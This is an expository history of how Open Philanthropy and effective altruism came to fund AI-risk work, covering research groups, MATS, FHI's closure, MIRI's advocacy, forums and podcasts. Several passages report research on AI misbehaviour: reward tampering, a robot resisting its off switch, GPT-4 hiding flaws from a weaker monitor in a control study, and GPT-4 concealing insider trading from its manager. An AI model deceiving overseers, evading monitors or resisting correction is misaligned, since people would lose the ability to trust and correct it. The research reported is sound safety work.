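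Karnofsky moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked on AI. In *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years* (2016), he recalls learning that most researchers in the field were uninterested in the institute's concerns or feared looking unserious if they discussed them. They did not seem to have the strong counterargument he had assumed existed. In January 2014, he and his colleagues began a short investigation of AI risk.

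The reception of *Superintelligence* then surprised Karnofsky. He had skimmed it before publication and thought its message was very similar to the one the Singularity Institute, now MIRI, had been repeating without much success. He would have predicted that AI researchers would ignore or attack the book. Instead, public figures praised it, and Stuart Russell, a mainstream AI researcher, agreed that aligning machines' values with people's was a problem. Karnofsky found the published criticisms weak, and none of the AI researchers he read used his argument about tools.

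The physicist Max Tegmark, Tallinn and others founded the Future of Life Institute in 2014. In January 2015, it brought AI researchers together with people worried about the risks at a conference in Puerto Rico, and many of them signed an open letter calling for research to make AI robust and beneficial. Reports from the conference convinced Karnofsky that his guess about a hidden counterargument was wrong. He did not treat the letter as an endorsement of Bostrom, and it was too broad to count as one.

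Days later Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million to pass on to researchers. Nearly 300 teams applied, and in July the institute announced grants to 37 of them, worth about $7 million in total. Open Philanthropy contributed nearly $1.2 million. A panel of experts chose the winners, and Karnofsky says his staff would not have taken part if they had been expected to do this themselves.

Karnofsky's inference deserves some caution, because if few researchers had thought about the problem, their failure to produce a counterargument is weak evidence that none exists. He partly recognised this, since he concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise. He also said he knew of nobody who had clearly thought harder about the risks than Bostrom or MIRI's staff. That is a reason to listen to them, but people who spend years studying a danger often found it plausible to begin with.

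### The 2016 case for making AI a priority

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, introduced the term "transformative AI". Besides the rough comparison with the agricultural and industrial revolutions, he gave a more detailed definition, under which any one of these would qualify:

- AI that could do everything human scientists do, unaided, to develop a technology that drives a change on that scale.
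- AI that could do the tasks making up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or over half of its wages, at a cost similar to that of employing people.
- AI-based surveillance, weapons or other technology powerful enough to be the main driver of such a change.

An AI could meet the definition without being conscious or matching people at everything. For example, it could be excellent at chemistry and still be unable to hold a conversation.

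Karnofsky put the probability of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more, and called this estimate moderately robust. He was highly confident that a thorough investigation would put it at 1% or more. Open Philanthropy later restated the forecast as at least 10% by 2036. He first looked at surveys. In the one he trusted most, leading AI researchers estimated when there would be a 10% chance of machines doing most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Their median answer was 2024, but he gave the answers little weight because he thought they were mostly off the cuff.

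Karnofsky relied more on three young AI researchers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, whom he described as close friends he had met through GiveWell and effective altruism. They and three others listed the main kinds of reasoning that AI could not yet do. The list did not look especially long, and deep learning, which trains large networks on data, might solve several items at once. Deep learning had already cut the error rate in a standard image-recognition contest from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015, compared with 5.1% for a trained person. Karnofsky thought one to three more breakthroughs about as general as deep learning might be enough. Together, the six researchers' views pointed to a probability of 10% or more.

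He acknowledged that this evidence was weak. The six were not a representative sample, their discussions were private, and he saw a risk that he was in an "echo chamber". To correct for this, his staff sought out sceptics, requesting conversations with 35 researchers and holding 25. They met fewer strong sceptics than they expected, but a few prominent researchers who might have been highly sceptical declined to talk, and most of the others had not thought much about the risks. The exercise showed that most researchers did not find his plans foolish, but it could do little to confirm the 10%.

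Karnofsky's companion essay, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, distinguished misuse of AI, for example by an authoritarian government, from accidents in which a capable system pursues a badly specified goal. He did not think a catastrophic accident was very likely, because he expected people to take precautions, but he thought the stakes made even a modest chance important.

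Karnofsky judged the problem neglected because few people worked on it, even though AI attracted enormous investment. Most of the few organisations devoted to the risks had ties to effective altruism, and their staff rarely had much experience of mainstream AI research. University departments gave researchers little incentive to study dangers from machines that did not yet exist. Musk, the only large private donor Karnofsky knew of in the area, had turned his attention to OpenAI, then a non-profit research company, which received a grant from Open Philanthropy in 2017. Karnofsky conceded that the AI companies might end up doing all the useful safety work themselves. In 2015 he had worried that the publicity that convinced him had also convinced enough other donors to make his money unnecessary.

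For a long time, Karnofsky's main doubt had been whether anyone could do useful work so early. He changed his mind partly because researchers could now describe specific technical problems. For example, a program that learns to play a video game by maximising its score might, if it were far more capable and had access to the outside world, tamper with the signal that reports the score. It might behave perfectly in every test until it could do this. Researchers could look for ways to prevent such behaviour before anyone built a dangerous system. He was much less keen on government action, and thought regulating AI in 2016 would probably be unhelpful or even counterproductive.

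In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) called the effective altruism community the closest thing Open Philanthropy had to a natural "peer group". Beckstead, by then Karnofsky's colleague and housemate, took charge of grants to help the community grow. Open Philanthropy had started funding the growth of a community whose members had helped persuade it about AI. Karnofsky said that his changing social circle had played a relatively minor part in changing his mind, a claim outsiders cannot check.

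### Are the probabilities tiny?

Dylan Matthews, a Vox journalist who supported effective altruism, attended the EA Global conference at Google's headquarters in the summer of 2015 and came away worried. AI risk had dominated an event that he associated with helping the poor. He objected to multiplying a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction by a vast number of future people, because this reasoning could justify almost anything, including paying a wizard who claims that only his spell can save humanity.

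Matthews also pointed out that nobody can measure such small effects, so a donor has no evidence to tell whether a donation lowers the risk of extinction by 10⁻¹⁷ or by 10⁻⁶⁶. If the future could hold 10⁵² lives, the first reduction saves 10³⁵ lives in expectation and the second saves practically nobody.

Supporters of work on AI risk replied that their probabilities were nowhere near this small. The blogger Scott Alexander argued that it would take absurd confidence to assign a chance like 10⁻⁶⁶ to anything so poorly understood. Karnofsky, who had made Matthews's complaint himself in 2012, reported that staff at MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute usually argued for probabilities of at least 1% or 10% for their main scenarios. He defended his own 10% estimate by saying that his investigation could have produced a lower number. He gave a lower probability, no more than 5%, to the idea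 that meat grown from stem cells would compete with ordinary meat within 20 years.

This reply is sound about the danger itself, but a donor also needs to know the chance that a donation will prevent the disaster, which is much smaller. The table shows a hypothetical case in which a funder spends $10 million. It uses Karnofsky's 10%, assumes that transformative AI would have a 5% chance of killing everyone, and counts only the roughly seven billion people alive at the time.

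| | Optimistic guess | Pessimistic guess |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of transformative AI within 20 years | 10% | 10% |
| Chance that it then kills everyone | 5% | 5% |
| Share of that risk the $10 million removes | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| Chance that the money prevents extinction | 5 in a million | 5 in 100 million |
| Existing lives saved, in expectation | 35,000 | 350 |
| Cost per life | about $290 | about $29,000 |

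On the optimistic guess, AI safety saves more lives per dollar than bednets, which save a life for around $3,500, even without counting future people. So the case for AI safety does not have to depend on 10⁵² lives or on chances as small as 10⁻¹⁷. But on the pessimistic guess, bednets are about eight times better, and in 2016 nobody had evidence to choose between 0.1% and 0.001%. Donors who reply that future generations make this difference irrelevant are returning to the argument that Matthews criticised.

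Beckstead and the philosopher Teruji Thomas later argued that a rule of ignoring very small probabilities has problems too. Suppose a dying woman has a ticket that guarantees her one more year of life. She can swap it for a 99.9% chance of ten years, then swap that for a slightly smaller chance of a hundred years, and so on, with each swap multiplying the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Each swap seems worthwhile, but after 50,000 of them her chance of living is about 2 in 10²². If she always accepts, she gives up a guaranteed year for almost certain death. If she stops at some point, she has to turn down ten times as much life to avoid a trivial extra risk. Philosophers have not agreed on a solution, so it is unreasonable to demand that donors find one before funding anything uncertain, but it is reasonable to ask them for evidence about how much their money changes.

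### What became of the 2012 objections

Karnofsky largely gave up the distinction between tools and agents, partly for technical reasons. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn rewards, might make an agent easier to build than a tool. Deep learning also produces systems whose reasoning is very hard to inspect, whereas users were supposed to be able to see how his tool reached its answers. He also gave the weaker reason that AI researchers didn't use the argument, but most of them had not considered the question. The chatbots of the early 2020s at first resembled his tools, because they answered questions and left people to act. Companies then connected the same kind of model to browsers and computers so that it could act on its own, much as Muehlhauser's point about incentives would suggest.

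Nobody answered Karnofsky's objection that a Friendly AI would probably fail on its first real trial, but he stopped pressing it because he no longer had to choose between funding MIRI's plan and doing nothing. In 2016 he proposed funding work that included experiments on existing machine-learning systems, which give researchers some of the feedback he had found missing. These experiments can't fully reproduce the case he feared in 2012, a machine far more powerful than anything its makers have tested.

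Karnofsky's complaint about the long chain of assumptions became much weaker when he shifted the discussion to transformative AI, which can arrive gradually and through many kinds of system, without a sudden jump to AGI. A catastrophic accident still requires several further steps, and he acknowledged that only some kinds of transformative AI could cause one.

He still opposed arguments from tiny probabilities and said his new position did not rely on them. He still had some doubts about MIRI, although he thought it had become better organised and more focused. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 while expressing strong reservations about its research.

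## 2017 to 2024: research groups and training programmes

By the end of 2016 Open Philanthropy had made AI risk a priority, but few people were ready to work on it. Alexander Berger, who now runs the funder, recalls in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that shortages of talent and clear strategy held back the early work. Open Philanthropy therefore mainly funded young research centres and training programmes. In 2022, 80,000 Hours estimated that about 400 people worldwide worked directly on preventing an AI catastrophe. The current figure on effective altruism's main website is a few thousand. The two estimates may use different definitions, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large increase.

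### The main groups

| Group | Founder and year | Main or early funder | Research question | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | Eliezer Yudkowsky, 2000 | Private donors, later Open Philanthropy | How to align a superintelligence; now, how to stop anyone building one | Campaigns for a worldwide halt |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) | Stuart Russell, 2016 | Open Philanthropy | How can a machine serve preferences it doesn't fully know? | At the University of California, Berkeley |
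| Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) | Allan Dafoe, 2017 | Open Philanthropy | How should governments and companies manage advanced AI? | Independent non-profit |
| Global Priorities Institute | Hilary Greaves, 2018 | Open Philanthropy | What do philosophy and economics imply about doing the most good? | Closed in 2025 |
| Rethink Priorities | Marcus Davis and Peter Wildeford, 2018 | Open Philanthropy and individual donors | Which causes and projects help people and animals most? | Active non-profit |
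| Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) | Jason Matheny, 2019 | Open Philanthropy | How do AI and other new technologies affect national security? | At Georgetown University |
| Redwood Research | Buck Shlegeris, Nate Thomas and Bill Zito, 2021 | Open Philanthropy | How can people safely use an AI they don't trust? | Active non-profit |
| Alignment Research Center (ARC) | Paul Christiano, 2021 | Open Philanthropy and other donors | Can mathematics explain what a neural network is doing? | Active non-profit |
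| METR | Beth Barnes, 2022, as part of ARC | Donors to the Audacious Project | What can AI systems do without human help? | Tests leading models |
| Epoch AI | Jaime Sevilla, 2022 | Open Philanthropy | How fast is AI improving, and why? | Publishes data and forecasts |
| Center for AI Safety | Dan Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang, 2022 | Open Philanthropy | How can developers make models more reliable and harder to misuse? | Research and advocacy |
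| Apollo Research | Marius Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2023 | Open Philanthropy | Will AI systems deceive the people who use them? | Tests leading models |

In January 2019 Open Philanthropy gave Georgetown $55 million over five years to start CSET, a policy research group. It was the largest of the early grants, about ten times CHAI's first. CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) before running IARPA, a research agency for US intelligence. His staff studied practical questions for officials in Washington, such as which countries build the machines used to make advanced chips. GovAI, which began inside FHI, paid more attention to what AI companies might do and how rival governments could cooperate.

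The technical groups started from different ideas of what could go wrong. At CHAI, Russell argued that engineers should stop giving machines fixed goals. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), he, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and two colleagues imagined a robot with a plan whose value to its owner, u, it doesn't know. The robot can carry out the plan, switch itself off, or let the owner decide. If the owner always judges correctly, these options are worth, on average:

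- carry out the plan: E[u]
- switch off: 0
- let the owner decide: E[max(u, 0)]

Asking the owner is never worse than the other two options, because the owner stops the plan exactly when it would do harm. Suppose the plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Going ahead is worth 2 on average, and asking is worth 6. A robot that wants to serve its owner therefore has a reason to leave the off switch alone.

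But that reason depends on the robot being uncertain and the owner being competent. If the owner judges wrongly 40% of the time, asking is also worth only 2. A robot that is sure its plan is good gains nothing by asking. It might be sure because its designers gave it a mistaken model of what people want, and then it would resist correction when people most needed to correct it.

Redwood Research came to work on what to do if alignment fails. In a 2023 paper on "AI control", Ryan Greenblatt, Shlegeris and two colleagues treated OpenAI's GPT-4 as a model that might be working against its users, and told it to hide flaws in computer code. They had the weaker GPT-3.5 look for suspicious code and sent the most suspicious cases to people, who had time to check only a few. A company could use a method like this without knowing its model's goals, as long as the weaker model can still detect what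 the stronger one hides.

ARC began with a harder theoretical problem, which Christiano and his colleagues illustrated with an AI that guards a diamond. A thief might steal the diamond and put a photograph of it in front of the security camera, so that the diamond still appears to be in place. The AI's internal workings may contain the information that the diamond is gone, and the researchers wanted to train the AI to say so. But people can only mark its answers in cases they can check, and in those cases an AI that tells the truth gives the same answers as one that says whatever a person watching the camera would believe. Yudkowsky's example of the smiling faces had raised the same difficulty.

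Apollo and METR test existing systems. In a 2023 experiment, Apollo's researchers had GPT-4 act as a stock trader under pressure to make money. It traded on an insider tip and then hid the reason from its manager. This proved that a model could deceive someone without an instruction to do so, but not that models often would. METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, gives the same tasks to an AI, and works out the length of task at which the AI succeeds half the time. Berger notes that METR is struggling to continue these measurements because the newest models complete too many of its tasks. (In 2026 METR also investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on another company.)

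Rethink Priorities and the Global Priorities Institute compared causes. For example, researchers at Rethink Priorities tried to estimate how much welfare a chicken or a shrimp can have relative to a person, which affects how much a donor should spend on animals. Although Rethink Priorities didn't work mainly on AI, it helped start Epoch AI, an AI research group, by handling its administration in its first years.

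### From a student group to a job

A second-year computer science student might start by joining an effective altruism or AI safety group at her university, which offers free dinners and weekly discussions. The organiser suggests an introductory course. BlueDot Impact, a non-profit that grew out of the effective altruism group in Cambridge, runs the best-known one, and Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, wrote its first reading list. Participants read a few papers each week and discuss them in a small group with someone who knows the subject.

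She then applies for a free call with 80,000 Hours. Its advisers ask which problems she thinks are most pressing, how much she could contribute in a given job, and how well the work suits her. They also ask about "career capital", the skills, contacts and reputation that would help her later. The charity promoted earning to give early on, but by 2015 it was telling most readers to do something else. As Open Philanthropy's budget grew, good applicants became harder to find than money.

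80,000 Hours also taught its readers to ask what would happen if they turned a job down. If a reader would do 100 units of good as a researcher and the next applicant would do 80, taking the job adds only 20, plus whatever good the other applicant then does elsewhere. A prestigious job at a charity can therefore be less valuable than it seems. The question is hard to answer, though, because candidates seldom know who came second.

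The adviser recommends a research fellowship. The best known is MATS, which originally stood for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars and, according to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, now stands for Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security. For summer 2026, MATS used a language model to reject applicants who clearly fell short and to score the rest. In the track for experimental research, the score was:

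score = 0.50 × research skill × relevance + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Relevance was 1 for experience directly related to the research, 0.85 for experience in a neighbouring area and 0.60 for anything more distant. Suppose our student scores 8 out of 10 for research skill, 6 for technical execution and 7 for soft skills. If her experience is directly relevant, her total is 7.15. If it is distant, her total is 5.55, and she ranks below someone with directly relevant experience who scores only 5 for research skill and matches her other scores. This seems to conflict with MATS's claim to seek people whom "traditional pipelines might overlook", which MATS repeated when it advertised its next round.

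About 600 people reached the final stage of MATS's selection process, where they applied to particular mentors and the mentors ranked them. Those chosen spend 12 weeks in Berkeley or London on a research project. The 2026 fellows got a $15,000 stipend, $12,000 for computing, and free housing and meals, and some could stay on for six months or more. MATS's *Summer 2026* lists mentors from Redwood, ARC, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Fellows then apply for jobs at places like these, with a reference from someone who may already work there.

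### How much difference does MATS make?

In 2019, Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to what became MATS, then a side project of some students connected with the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative. MATS had five fellows in its first cohort and no permanent full-time staff. By Berger's account, it now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people, admits 4–7% of applicants, and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. He says alumni make up a meaningful share of the safety staff at some of the biggest AI companies and government institutes. Berger discloses that his wife joined MATS as a research manager in December 2025.

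These are MATS's own figures, which its funder repeats. MATS gives the same admission rate on its website, and the summer 2026 numbers are consistent with it. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* counts 2,210 completed applications for about 120 places, a rate of 5.4%. Three cohorts earlier there were 878 applications. MATS had 527 alumni by the time it recruited for autumn 2026, and it says 80% of those who finished before 2025 work in AI safety or security. Leaving out recent graduates is reasonable, since they may still be looking for work, but it makes the claim narrower than Berger's.

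Donors can't judge MATS's effect from the 80% figure alone, even if it is accurate. MATS accepts one applicant in twenty and selects for skill and commitment, so its alumni should be expected to do well. If 65% of them would have found safety jobs anyway, MATS would have brought 15% of a 120-person cohort into the field, or 18 people rather than 96. MATS could estimate its effect better by comparing fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place.

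In a 2025 survey, MATS asked alumni how the programme had helped them. They mentioned increased skill 32 times, a stronger CV 30 times, professional contacts 24 times and a mentor's reference 21 times. Some of these benefits help alumni compete for jobs, which may change who gets hired without increasing the number of researchers. MATS warns that the survey overrepresents successful and engaged alumni, because people chose whether to answer.

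There is better evidence that MATS helped to create new organisations. In a MATS advertisement, Hobbhahn, an alumnus and a founder of Apollo, says that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened" without the programme. MATS had reason to pick a flattering quotation, but Hobbhahn is well placed to know how Apollo began. MATS also says that about 10% of its alumni have co-founded AI safety start-ups.

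### Why the Future of Humanity Institute closed

FHI had trained researchers before MATS existed. In 2018 it began a two-year scheme for young scholars and paid for doctoral places at Oxford. Just before the pandemic it had about 40 staff. Open Philanthropy had given it £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, and the donation behind the second grant was then the largest Oxford's philosophy faculty had received. But FHI never spent much of the money. The faculty had too few administrators to handle the hiring, and in 2020 it froze FHI's hiring and fundraising. FHI could not easily replace researchers who left. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

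In FHI's final report, Sandberg describes "a gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". Getting one small grant into FHI's account took 308 emails after the funder and the university had approved it. Sandberg accepts that FHI was partly to blame, writing that it didn't put enough effort into university politics, several times misjudged how other parts of Oxford would take its messages, and kept its informal structure after outgrowing it.

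Oxford has said much less. In a statement quoted in the Oxford Times article *Oxford University close Elon Musk funded humanity institute*, the university said, "We regularly consider the best structures for conducting our academic research". It also reported the decision to close FHI and acknowledged the institute's contribution to the field. A spokesperson told Cherwell, the student newspaper, that the decision was "difficult". Oxford did not explain in either statement what was wrong with FHI's structure. Bostrom told Ough that the university's stated reason was a lack of capacity to manage the institute.

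Ough's reporting suggests that the faculty wanted papers in prestigious philosophy journals, while FHI, which employed more non-philosophers than philosophers, wanted ideas that might improve the world. The university also objected to small breaches of its rules, such as using Gmail and travelling without risk assessments. Cotton-Barratt, who ran the scheme for young scholars, resigned in 2021. In his resignation letter, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but said that Bostrom delegated badly and put his own research ahead of relations with the university. FHI also asked Open Philanthropy to press the vice-chancellor for more autonomy, which staff told Ough was badly received.

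The scandals of 2022 and 2023 can't have started the dispute, because FHI's hiring freeze began in 2020. Bankman-Fried's company collapsed in late 2022, after FHI staff had visited him in the Bahamas. In January 2023 Bostrom published and apologised for a 1996 email in which he had called black people less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur. Oxford suspended him, investigated, and told him in August that it did not consider him a racist. These events may have made FHI harder to defend in 2023, although Bostrom says the university told him the email played no part in the closure, and Oxford has not contradicted him.

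The Global Priorities Institute, which belonged to the same faculty as FHI and had close ties to effective altruism, survived FHI's closure in 2024. Ough calls it "less zany" and more academically legible. Its survival suggests that Oxford's philosophers were not simply trying to expel effective altruists, although its own closure a year later weakens that evidence.

GovAI, which had become FHI's largest team, left the university in 2021 to escape the faculty's restrictions, and so survived FHI's closure. Most of the newer groups in the table began as independent non-profits, which could hire quickly but without a university's reputation or academic standards to draw on.

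### MIRI turns to advocacy

MIRI changed direction several times before it gave up on research as its main task. MIRI says it spent about 2006 to 2012 building communities concerned with existential risk and clear thinking. From 2013 it concentrated on "agent foundations", the mathematics of how an ideal reasoner would make decisions, for example when it has to reason about a copy of itself. From 2017 to 2020 it tried a new programme that needed much more engineering. It kept most of that work private and told supporters in late 2020 that progress had fallen short of its hopes.

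In January 2024 MIRI announced that policy and public communication were now its top priorities. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) explains that staff had become more pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments might agree to stop developing the most advanced AI for a very long time. Malo Bourgon, previously MIRI's chief operating officer, became chief executive. In its communications strategy, MIRI says its objective is to persuade major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide.

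If researchers will probably not solve alignment in time, slowing AI becomes more valuable, but that doesn't make governments any more likely to agree to it. MIRI acknowledged that persuading them would not be easy but argued that it was still the most viable path. Someone who thinks alignment is hard but partly solvable could reasonably prefer Redwood's work on control, which might reduce the danger even without a treaty.

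MIRI continued to do some research. Its new technical governance team studies in detail how a halt could work. A member of MIRI's communications staff told an EA Forum user that MIRI still did some alignment research, "though much less than before".

### Did a few funders choose the research agendas?

Critics object that a field with one dominant funder will study whatever the funder finds plausible, and they have some reason for concern. Open Philanthropy funded 80,000 Hours, which advised students to enter the field; MATS, which trained them; and many of the groups that could then hire them. A student who followed this route might meet only senior people whose jobs depended partly on the same donors.

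But some evidence suggests that funders gave the groups considerable freedom. FHI had less freedom before Open Philanthropy funded it, when it took on some projects partly to pay the bills. Sandberg writes that the large unrestricted grants let researchers expand in the directions they thought most useful. Berger says that early grantees in AI safety had a lot of flexibility, and the groups used it to pursue different approaches. ARC looked for mathematical guarantees, while Redwood planned for models that nobody could trust. Redwood had first tried to train a model never to describe injuries, then studied the inner workings of networks, and later turned to control. In 2025 three people left Epoch AI to start Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, which many of Epoch's supporters considered harmful.

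MIRI is a stronger test because it took up a cause that its largest past funder had not chosen. In 2020, Open Philanthropy had awarded it $7.7 million over two years. After changing strategy, MIRI relied on other donors and on its reserves, which it expected to last about two years (MIRI, 2024). In *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), MIRI thanks the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money largely from Jaan Tallinn, for a matching grant. It also thanks an anonymous donor and about 50 people who gave roughly $5,000 or more.

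So a group could disagree with the main funder and survive, but growing was harder. In December 2025, MIRI was unsure whether it would hire one or two more communications staff or many, partly because of its budget (MIRI, 2025). Funders can shape a field by letting some groups expand faster than others, even if they never tell researchers what to study. The groups also shared their funders' premise that advanced AI might cause a catastrophe. Their disagreements are good evidence that they had freedom within that premise, but nobody can observe the projects that researchers never proposed because they expected a refusal.

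Open Philanthropy has also become more specific about what it wants. In early 2025 it published a detailed list of priority research directions in technical safety and invited proposals, which helped it more than triple its spending in that area. Berger warns his staff against treating grantees "almost like subcontractors", but he also wants staff to take more responsibility for whole problems and help start organisations. He admits that these aims conflict.

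Researchers have also influenced the funder. Berger writes that he at first doubted that work on AI risk was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought, and that he kept expecting AI progress to slow. His evidence that it hasn't includes METR's measurements and an index of AI capabilities from Epoch, which his organisation has funded. A funder that learns from its grantees can hear its own assumptions repeated. METR and Epoch reduce that risk by publishing their results and methods, so people who don't share those assumptions can check the numbers.

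## 2017 to 2024: forums, newsletters and podcasts

Researchers at these groups often posted an argument online months before writing a paper about it, and many never wrote the paper. An author might share a Google document with a few colleagues, revise it, and post it on LessWrong, the EA Forum or the AI Alignment Forum, where readers voted on it and debated it in the comments. Newsletter writers and podcast hosts passed some of these ideas on to people who did not read the forums.

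### How the forums rank writing

Anyone can open an account on LessWrong or the EA Forum and post. According to the EA Forum's user manual, a moderator checks each newcomer's first post before it reaches the front page, mainly to keep out spam. LessWrong, a non-profit that relies on donations, is more selective. Its moderators look at every new post and, according to its FAQ, reserve the front page for writing that is broadly relevant, does not depend on recent events and tries to explain rather than persuade.

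Readers vote posts and comments up or down, and the net total is the item's karma. An author's karma is the sum over everything she has written, and the more she has, the more her own votes count. On the EA Forum a normal vote is worth one point, or two from someone with at least 1,000 karma. A reader who holds the button down casts a strong vote, and EA Forum's *Vote strength* gives its value:

| Voter's karma | 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 500,000 |
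|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points per strong vote | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 13 | 16 |

New posts need less karma than old ones to appear near the top. LessWrong uses the formula of Hacker News, a site where programmers share links. In simplified form it is:

ranking score = karma ÷ (age in hours + 2)^g

The people who run a site choose g. If g is 1.5, a 14-hour-old post needs eight times the karma of a two-hour-old post to rank equally. A few strong votes in the first hours can therefore determine how many people see a post.

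In 2022 LessWrong began letting readers vote separately on whether they agree with a comment, and the EA Forum copied the feature. Agreement votes don't affect karma or ranking, so a reader can upvote a well-argued comment even if she disagrees with its conclusion.

LessWrong's moderators also pick about three posts a week to "curate", and by January 2025 they were emailing these posts to over 30,000 subscribers. Authors can arrange posts into sequences, like chapters in a book. The site's core reading includes Yudkowsky's posts and a collection of Scott Alexander's essays.

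The AI Alignment Forum is much more exclusive. LessWrong's developers launched it on 29 October 2018 to replace a smaller forum that MIRI had built. It opened with 50 to 100 members, who could post directly. Habryka (2018), in *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*, explained that everything on the forum also appears on LessWrong, where anyone can comment, and that members can promote good LessWrong posts to the Alignment Forum. Since August 2021 outsiders have also been able to submit work for review. They get a decision within three days, with at least one sentence of explanation if the work is rejected. AI Alignment Forum's *Welcome & FAQ!* warns that even professional alignment researchers may not qualify for membership.

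The Alignment Forum had help from inside the effective altruism movement, although it is not an effective altruist organisation. In *Introducing the AI Alignment Forum (FAQ)* (Habryka and colleagues, 2018), the forum's developers thank EA Grants (a programme of the Centre for Effective Altruism) and Nick Beckstead (then at Open Philanthropy), among others.

### From a prize entry to a research paper

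Prizes gave people a reason to finish their posts. In November 2017 the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, Vladimir Slepnev and Paul Christiano offered $5,000 for new ideas about alignment. They received over 40 entries and raised the prize money to $15,000 (Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano, 2018, *Announcement*). The $5,000 first prize went to Scott Garrabrant of MIRI for *Goodhart Taxonomy*, which he posted on LessWrong on 30 December, a day before the deadline.

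Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to stop being useful once people use it as a target. EA Forum Wiki gives the example of a university that promotes researchers according to how many papers they publish. Garrabrant argued that measures fail in at least four ways, and the same university can illustrate them all:

- Regressional: the researcher with the most papers was probably also lucky, so her work is less exceptional than her total suggests.
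- Extremal: among ordinary researchers, more papers may go with more good research, but someone who publishes 200 a year is probably doing something else.
- Causal: the university buys software that speeds up the writing of papers. The totals rise and the research stays the same.
- Adversarial: researchers who want promotion cut one paper into three.

Karnofsky's correction for rough estimates of what donations achieve also works for the first kind. If true quality and random error follow equally wide bell curves, someone who scores 4 points above the mean is probably only about 2 points above it in quality. The top scorer is still the best choice, but will probably fall short of their score. The other three kinds can make the top scorer a bad choice, which is more worrying for anyone who trains a powerful AI to maximise a score.

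David Manheim, a policy researcher, thought the post was confused about the causal and adversarial kinds, and worked with Garrabrant to make the distinctions more precise. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) released *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* as a preprint on 13 March. Manheim wrote in a comment that they left out some points specific to AI, partly because they had trouble agreeing on them and partly because he wanted the paper to be useful in other fields.

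Garrabrant and his MIRI colleague Abram Demski then used the four mechanisms in a research agenda on "embedded" agents, which are part of the world they reason about and so can't observe it from outside, the way a chess player observes the board. The Alignment Forum opened in October 2018 with their sequence of posts, which they turned into a paper, *Embedded Agency*, in February 2019.

The idea also reached experimental researchers. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied the effects of training a language model to score well with an automatic judge that imperfectly copies a better one. The model's score from the imperfect judge kept rising, but beyond some point its score from the better judge fell. They cited Manheim and Garrabrant's taxonomy as one of several theoretical accounts of the problem. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*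 (2026) still cites the taxonomy.

These citations show that researchers found the categories useful, but the experiments did not depend on them, and the law dates from 1975. The post is also unusual, since most forum posts are not cited this way. The evidence that the prize mattered is stronger. Garrabrant commented that the post had sat in his drafts for months, about 20% written, and that he probably wouldn't have finished it without the prize. Another reader said that the prize had persuaded him to work on alignment because it suggested that serious researchers wanted ideas from amateurs.

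More money did not always attract more entries. Mowshowitz and Slepnev reported in a later *Announcement* that the fourth round, at the end of 2018, drew only ten entries, although they gave out $20,000. In 2022 the Alignment Research Center ran a contest for solutions to the puzzle its staff had posed about the AI guarding a diamond. *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports 30 proposals and $70,000 in awards to eight people.

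### The 80,000 Hours Podcast

The charity 80,000 Hours started its podcast in June 2017 with Robert Wiblin as host. Interviews often last two or three hours, which gives guests time to explain a research plan and answer objections. The first guest was Miles Brundage, who studied AI policy at the Future of Humanity Institute. Dario Amodei, then a researcher at OpenAI, appeared a few weeks later, and Christiano appeared in 2018. The EA Forum's *80,000 Hours Podcast* lists Stuart Russell, Robin Hanson and Peter Singer among the other guests.

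The table uses figures from 80,000 Hours. The last row divides the hours by the number of subscribers.

| | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews released | 24 | 33 | 45 |
| Hours of listening and watching | 128,881 | 275,194 | 374,880 |
| Subscribers | 32,369 | 60,738 | 99,416 |
| Hours per subscriber | 4.0 | 4.5 | 3.8 |

Listening hours are a better guide than downloads, which include bots and people who stop after a few seconds. The audience tripled in four years, but the average subscriber still heard only about four hours a year, or one or two full interviews. Even that is an overestimate, because some of the hours come from people who don't subscribe. A small group presumably listens to nearly everything.

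80,000 Hours cares whether its podcast changes careers, and it relies on surveys to find out. In a 2023 survey, Open Philanthropy asked people what had interested them in working on global catastrophic risks. Of those who named 80,000 Hours as a significant influence, 45% said the podcast was an important part of it, according to *Changes to the 80k podcast*. In the 2024 survey of effective altruists, respondents said the podcast had helped them do good about as much as EA Global conferences had.

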